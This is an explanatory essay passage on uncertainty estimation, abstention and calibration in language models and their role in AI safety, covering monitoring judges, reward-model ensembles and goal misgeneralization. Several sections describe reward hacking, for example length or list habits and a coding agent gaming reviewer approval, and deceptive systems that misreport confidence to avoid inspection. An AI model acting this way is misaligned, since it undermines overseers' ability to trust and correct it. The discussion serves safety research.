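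They measured how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from the training texts, then subtracted its distance from a broad sample of web text. This score detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.958. Adding its rank to the perplexity rank raised the correlation with human ratings across all the datasets from 0.300 to 0.415. A system can then generate output when the combined score is good and abstain otherwise, which the team called selective generation.

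One of their translation results supports distinguishing unusual inputs from likely errors. Almost none of the scores could detect legal texts, which came from outside the training set. But the model translated legal texts well, so there was little reason to abstain from translating them.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Distance from the training data is hard to use with a large language model, whose training data are too broad to summarize this way. In 2023 Ren and colleagues used a different property. Language models' probabilities are often fairly well calibrated when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. So they turned free-form answers into multiple-choice questions:

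1. Sample four answers to the question and remove duplicates.
2. List them under letters, add "None of the above", and have the model choose.
3. Take the sampled answer whose letter got the highest probability, ignoring "None of the above".
4. Show the model that answer alone and ask whether it is factual, informative, unbiased and safe.
5. Subtract the probability of "None of the above" in step 2 from the probability of "Yes" in step 4. The result is the confidence score.

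The fourth step is needed because two correct answers in the list would split the probability between them, making an easy question look doubtful. The "None of the above" option covers the case where all four samples are wrong and the model would otherwise have to pick one.

The team tested this on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their main measure, calibration-AUC, is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Despite its name, it measures ranking, so it can be high even when the scores are far from true probabilities.

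| Score | PaLM-2, calibration-AUC | GPT-3, calibration-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| Average per token | 50.1 | 42.1 |
| Choice among samples, no "None of the above" | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Choice, then check | 73.8 | 51.7 |
| Choice, then check, with "None of the above" | 75.3 | not available |

With PaLM-2, a Google model, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones on text probability. The full method reached 75.3. Asking only whether a sampled answer was correct, with no multiple-choice step, reached 73.8, so most of the gain came from that check. With OpenAI's GPT-3, the method was near chance at 51.7, but the comparison isn't quite fair because OpenAI's interface did not return the probability of "None of the above".

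GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings, graded these answers in place of people, with whom it agrees 90–95% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the automatic judge agreed with people only 71% of the time, the method scored 52.1 against 49.8 for text probability. The evidence for self-evaluation in 2023 was therefore good for one model on one kind of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared self-checking with stronger likelihood scores across several model families and found that the results depended sharply on the task and the model.

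### Why models guess

Even a model with a usable confidence score may not abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation teach models to guess. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. If a wrong answer instead lost k points, answering would score better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3. The decision to refer a patient uses the same kind of calculation. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because adding new hallucination tests would leave the old incentive in place.

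Some evidence suggests that recent training has made models worse at abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of about 35,000 unanswerable questions, on which fine-tuning for reasoning degraded abstention by 24%. The form of the question matters too. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models wrongly affirmed that a made-up concept existed 16.2% of the time, but invented a meaning for one 33.4% of the time. Models that abstained more on made-up concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which suggests that some were just more reluctant to answer in general.

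Rescoring would not fix that. A penalty for wrong answers makes a model decline to answer more often, but this helps only if the model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

### Hedging instead of refusing

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones well enough. In their survey of the literature, confidence scores for factual questions mostly had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate among its answers to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer about 360 correctly and 19 incorrectly, and decline the other 621 or so. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about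 28% of its correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

The three researchers, two of them at Google, would rather have the model answer and hedge. They call their aim faithful uncertainty, which means that the doubt a model expresses in words should match its internal uncertainty, or how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, refusing them all loses sixty correct answers, while hedging keeps those sixty and marks the other forty as doubtful. Current models are poor at expressing their uncertainty faithfully, but it may be possible to train them to do so. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in each assertion, adds a hedge to match, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

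This seems right for a person reading an answer, who can check a doubtful date or ignore it. It helps less when software has to act on the answer, because a robot must either give a drug or withhold it. Somebody still has to set a threshold for acting, which again means losing some correct answers. Faithfulness is also weaker than calibration, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is faithful if it sounds certain. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. But weighing the harm of acting on a wrong answer against the harm of not acting requires the true chance of error, which a faithful model understates in these cases.

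### What stated confidence tracks

Many developers ask a model how confident it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were underconfident on easy tests and most overconfident on hard ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For the narrowest range, one year either way, the average probability they gave was 34.2%, while the true figure from life tables was 9.6%.

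*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems and then attempt them. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored, though nobody knew that rate beforehand. The estimates were still somewhat higher for the problems it resolved than for those it did not (AUROC 0.714). A developer could therefore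 use them to decide which problems to try first, but not as literal probabilities of success.

In other tasks, stated confidence doesn't even rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written, and for five of them, stated confidence carried no useful signal about correctness. This is one narrow and rather odd task, so it shouldn't count for much alone.

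*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models without extended reasoning, the probability of the chosen answer's letter predicted correctness better than confidence ratings on a labelled scale did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

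That result could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with the letter probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness at close to chance. This suggests that a model's abstentions can agree with its stated confidence while both are poor guides to whether its answers are correct. The letter probabilities would be a better basis for abstention, but they aren't available for many widely used models.

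## Its place in AI safety and the failures it may miss

Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors cited the same research agenda in 2016 and 2019, Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), when explaining why overconfident models are dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. It describes five problems that researchers could already experiment on, and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot.

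| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object | Right objective, too costly to check often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Right objective, harmful experiments |
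| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | Right objective, unfamiliar surroundings |

Amodei and colleagues want a model under distributional shift, where new data differs from its training data, to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or request human input. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings make highly confident errors on noisy ones. They also worry about a wrong diagnosis so confident that nobody checks it, and about an agent that overloads a power grid because it incorrectly predicts, with high confidence, that a region needs more power.

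Lakshminarayanan's research is largely about getting a model to detect when it is performing badly, which the agenda by Amodei and colleagues also demands. Both the agenda and the 2016 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the phrase "harmful or offensive" for confident errors. But the agenda covers more than his experiments do. Amodei and colleagues distrust methods that assume inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, because nobody can test that assumption without new labels. The distorted photographs that Ovadia and colleagues used satisfy the assumption by construction, since blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

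Confidence estimates also help somewhat with oversight and exploration. A robot that asks only about objects it is unsure of will ask fewer questions, and human checks on risky experiments are practical only if the agent can judge which experiments are risky. Confidence estimates help less with side effects and reward hacking, where the designer has specified the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues point out that harm can follow "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". No model uncertainty remains in that limit. For example, a robot that hides a mess under a rug may correctly predict, with full confidence, that its reward will rise.

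### Uncertainty in two later accounts of safety

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives uncertainty a supporting role. It distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing that it would. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or systems.

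Lakshminarayanan's work is most relevant to mistakes, which Shah and colleagues leave out of scope. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They still list four remedies: more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking actions before they take effect, and deploying in stages. Abstention isn't on the list, though a check that blocks doubtful actions would have a similar effect.

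Shah and colleagues also use uncertainty in their plan for overseeing AI systems. People can't review everything a widely used system does, so an AI judge that needs little compute would check each action and pass doubtful cases to a person or to a judge that uses more compute. They think this monitoring, along with training for robustness, benefits from models that maintain uncertainty and "may even require" them.

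The judge's decision resembles the decision to refer a patient to a doctor, and it can fail in the same way. A judge that underestimates the chance of harm lets the action through. Shah and colleagues therefore want judges to be well calibrated, including on unfamiliar data. They cite deep ensembles as one way to improve uncertainty estimates, but say such methods are often difficult to scale to large language models. They see more promise in training a model to state its uncertainty, testing whether its answers stay consistent, and reading its internal activations. Their view supports Lakshminarayanan's aim of reliable uncertainty estimates more than it supports deep ensembles, his best-known method.

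Rudner and Toner (2024) are more cautious in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introductory brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Rudner had co-authored Plex, the 2022 reliability paper by Tran and colleagues. The brief describes uncertainty estimates as an extra layer of safety for deployed systems, but says nobody can verify in advance that a system's estimates will be accurate under untested conditions. Ensembles usually do fairly well, but Rudner and Toner advise against relying on them where a user must trust the system to identify its own likely failures.

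They don't think more mathematically rigorous methods avoid the problem. Conformal prediction, for example, can give a temperature range that will contain the day's maximum on 95 days out of 100, but this guarantee holds only if the data in use come from the same source as the training data. Exact Bayesian inference would represent a model's uncertainty correctly, but it is infeasible for modern networks, and approximations to it don't guarantee a correct representation.

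### Confident and misaligned

Rudner and Toner worry about systems that fail without realizing it. Misalignment is a different concern because the system may know it is failing. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that knows its confident answers are wrong, even though they stand up to human scrutiny.

Calibration compares a model's confidence with a standard of correctness, which in practice means a set of labels or a person's judgement. A system can reliably meet that standard while pursuing a goal its designers would reject. Its confidence is then high and justified by that standard, so a rule that calls for help when confidence is low never triggers. A deceptive system has a further reason to sound confident, because admitting doubt would invite inspection.

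In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, a coding system earns reward when its changes to a program are deployed, and it learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code. Suppose it gives each change a 95% chance of approval and reviewers approve 95% of them. Its calibration error would be zero even if a tenth of the approved changes contained a security hole that the reviewers had missed. Developers could ask for the probability of a security hole instead, but to check those probabilities they would need to know which changes have one, and the reviewers can't tell them.

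Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, accepts part of this argument. He writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Neither he nor Shah and colleagues direct the point at Lakshminarayanan, so it is better to treat it as a doubt about the general approach. It hardly weakens the results on image classifiers, which have no goals that misreporting uncertainty would serve.

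A partial reply is to measure uncertainty inside the model instead of relying on its stated confidence. Kumaran's experiments had already shown that the probabilities of answer letters can track correctness better than stated confidence does. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 language models on five multiple-choice datasets. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of the chance that it was right. It still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. Plaut concludes that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. A model can therefore contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't convey. But these models had no reason to conceal anything, and the measurements might work less well on a model that did.

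### Reward models that share a mistake

Reward hacking is a good test of how far predictive uncertainty can help with a bad objective, because developers of language models often learn the objective from data. They show people pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

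so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then trains to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. As it changes, its answers become less like those that people compared, and the reward model becomes less reliable. The training itself causes the distribution shift.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, who thank Lakshminarayanan for discussions, tested whether ensembles of reward models would help in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they pretrained five models, then fine-tuned each one five times with different random seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the three-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each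 picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

Combining five reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem. The team had reward models choose among several candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with the original system's output. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean generally did no better than using the mean alone.

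The ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five hacks that survived:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
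- They also left out more of the numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues cite the original deep-ensembles paper for a possible reason, which is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest methods that explicitly represent distance from the human comparisons. SNGP has a similar aim for classifiers, but they did not test whether it would work here.

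Later researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that share one network with several output layers, add small trainable modules to a common model, or average the weights of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that, in the small-module and averaged-weight versions that they knew of, only the fine-tuning varied. Those designs reduce computation by not pretraining each member separately, although separate pretraining had helped most in the 2023 experiments.

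These results make the doubt about misaligned systems more precise. When the objective is a learned model, some reward hacking is a prediction error on unfamiliar data, so Lakshminarayanan's methods apply to it more directly than the 2016 list of problems suggests. Other reward hacking involves no prediction error. Shah and colleagues point out that human raters may prefer longer answers. If so, a reward model that favours length predicts their ratings correctly, and even a perfect uncertainty estimate shouldn't flag the long answers.

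### The coin and the wall

Plaut and his collaborators tested the case of a capable agent with the wrong goal more directly, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping well and avoiding enemies. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall both fit the training data, so the agent had no way to identify the intended goal from those data.

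The agent could hand control to a "mentor" for the rest of the level, and the researchers compared several rules for when to do so. An ensemble-based rule did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked for help whenever the probability it gave its preferred action fell below a threshold, which is about the simplest form of predictive uncertainty. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. That works in CoinRun because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, and reaching the wall does no harm, but it would be a poor safeguard if the wrong goal were dangerous.

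Plaut considers all these methods moderately successful at best. He suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those the methods usually have to detect. The results come from one game, and low confidence was somewhat informative there. But they show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal while established detectors of unfamiliar inputs give little useful warning.

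### Uncertainty in a conversation

Language-model agents raise a separate difficulty because they can ask questions and look things up. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual division into model uncertainty and data uncertainty breaks down for these agents. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty seems irreducible from the question alone, but the agent can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Once the agent stops asking, any remaining uncertainty is irreducible again, so the classification depends on what the agent plans to do next.

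Kirchhof and colleagues question the division even outside conversations. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. By one common definition, its model uncertainty is at its maximum because the two remaining theories disagree completely, but by another it is close to zero because only two theories are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates carried nearly the same information.

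This criticism barely weakens the case for abstention, because deciding when to abstain requires only the overall chance of error. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from the practical task, and they accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to apply a threshold. Their objection is stronger against using a single number for everything. An agent could have 60% confidence because it lacks a fact, which it should look up, or because the request is ambiguous, in which case it should ask the user.

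Uncertainty is even harder to estimate over long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research still concerns single questions and answers, although people increasingly deploy agents on complex tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps with a 98% chance of getting each one right, and errors are independent, its chance of making no error is only about 67%. In practice, an early error can change what the agent sees later, so multiplying the confidence of each step may not give the right probability for the whole task.

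### Being unsure what people want

Kirchhof and colleagues also consider uncertainty about the task itself. They write the probability of an output y, given a conversation x, as an average over the tasks t that the user might have in mind:

P(y|x) = Σ_t P(y|t) × P(t|x)

The second factor is uncertainty about what someone wants. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan have worked on a stronger version of this idea, in which an agent treats human objectives as something to learn. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Pieter Abbeel, they worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. Amodei and colleagues discuss this as one approach to avoiding side effects.

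A small calculation shows why such an agent might accept supervision. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of benefiting the person by 10 and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the person knows which case is true and can veto the action, asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that was certain the action was worth 10 would expect to gain nothing by asking, so it would prefer to act if asking caused even a small delay.

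This proposal answers part of the doubt about wrong goals, but it relies on uncertainty about what people want, not about what will happen. A robot can be certain that a vase will break and still be unsure whether its owner would mind, and better calibrated predictions about the vase would not resolve that. The proposal therefore supports Lakshminarayanan's broad point that systems should act on their uncertainty, but it gives no independent support to his claims about predictive confidence. It also has a similar weakness, because an agent that is confidently wrong about what people want has little reason to ask them.

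Yoshua Bengio's proposals are closer to Lakshminarayanan's work. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a predictor with no goals of its own to estimate whether another system's planned action would cause harm. The predictor would consider several theories of how the world works and give weight to cautious ones that remain plausible. Suppose a theory with 90% probability gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a theory with 10% probability gives it a 40% chance. The average is about 4%, so a system that blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one if it used the average, but block it if it used the more cautious theory.

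That approach uses predictive uncertainty, which supports Lakshminarayanan's view that such uncertainty belongs in a safety system. It also avoids asking a possibly deceptive agent how confident it is. However, the predictor must include at least one plausible theory that predicts the danger. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models show that several learned models can all miss the same problem, and choosing the most cautious of them doesn't help then.

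Plaut's agenda comes closest to the abstention that Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors recommend. He wants agents to detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations and then ask for help or fall back on a safe action. In one experiment, 12 language models were tested on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. Adding instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the instructions may have worked partly by reminding the models about safety.

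To deal with agents that might misreport their uncertainty, Plaut wants to use his approach during training and to design agents that are unsure of their true objective, which would give them an incentive to ask. This combines Lakshminarayanan's use of uncertainty with Russell and Dragan's. Plaut and his collaborators have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is, which Plaut calls unrealistic.
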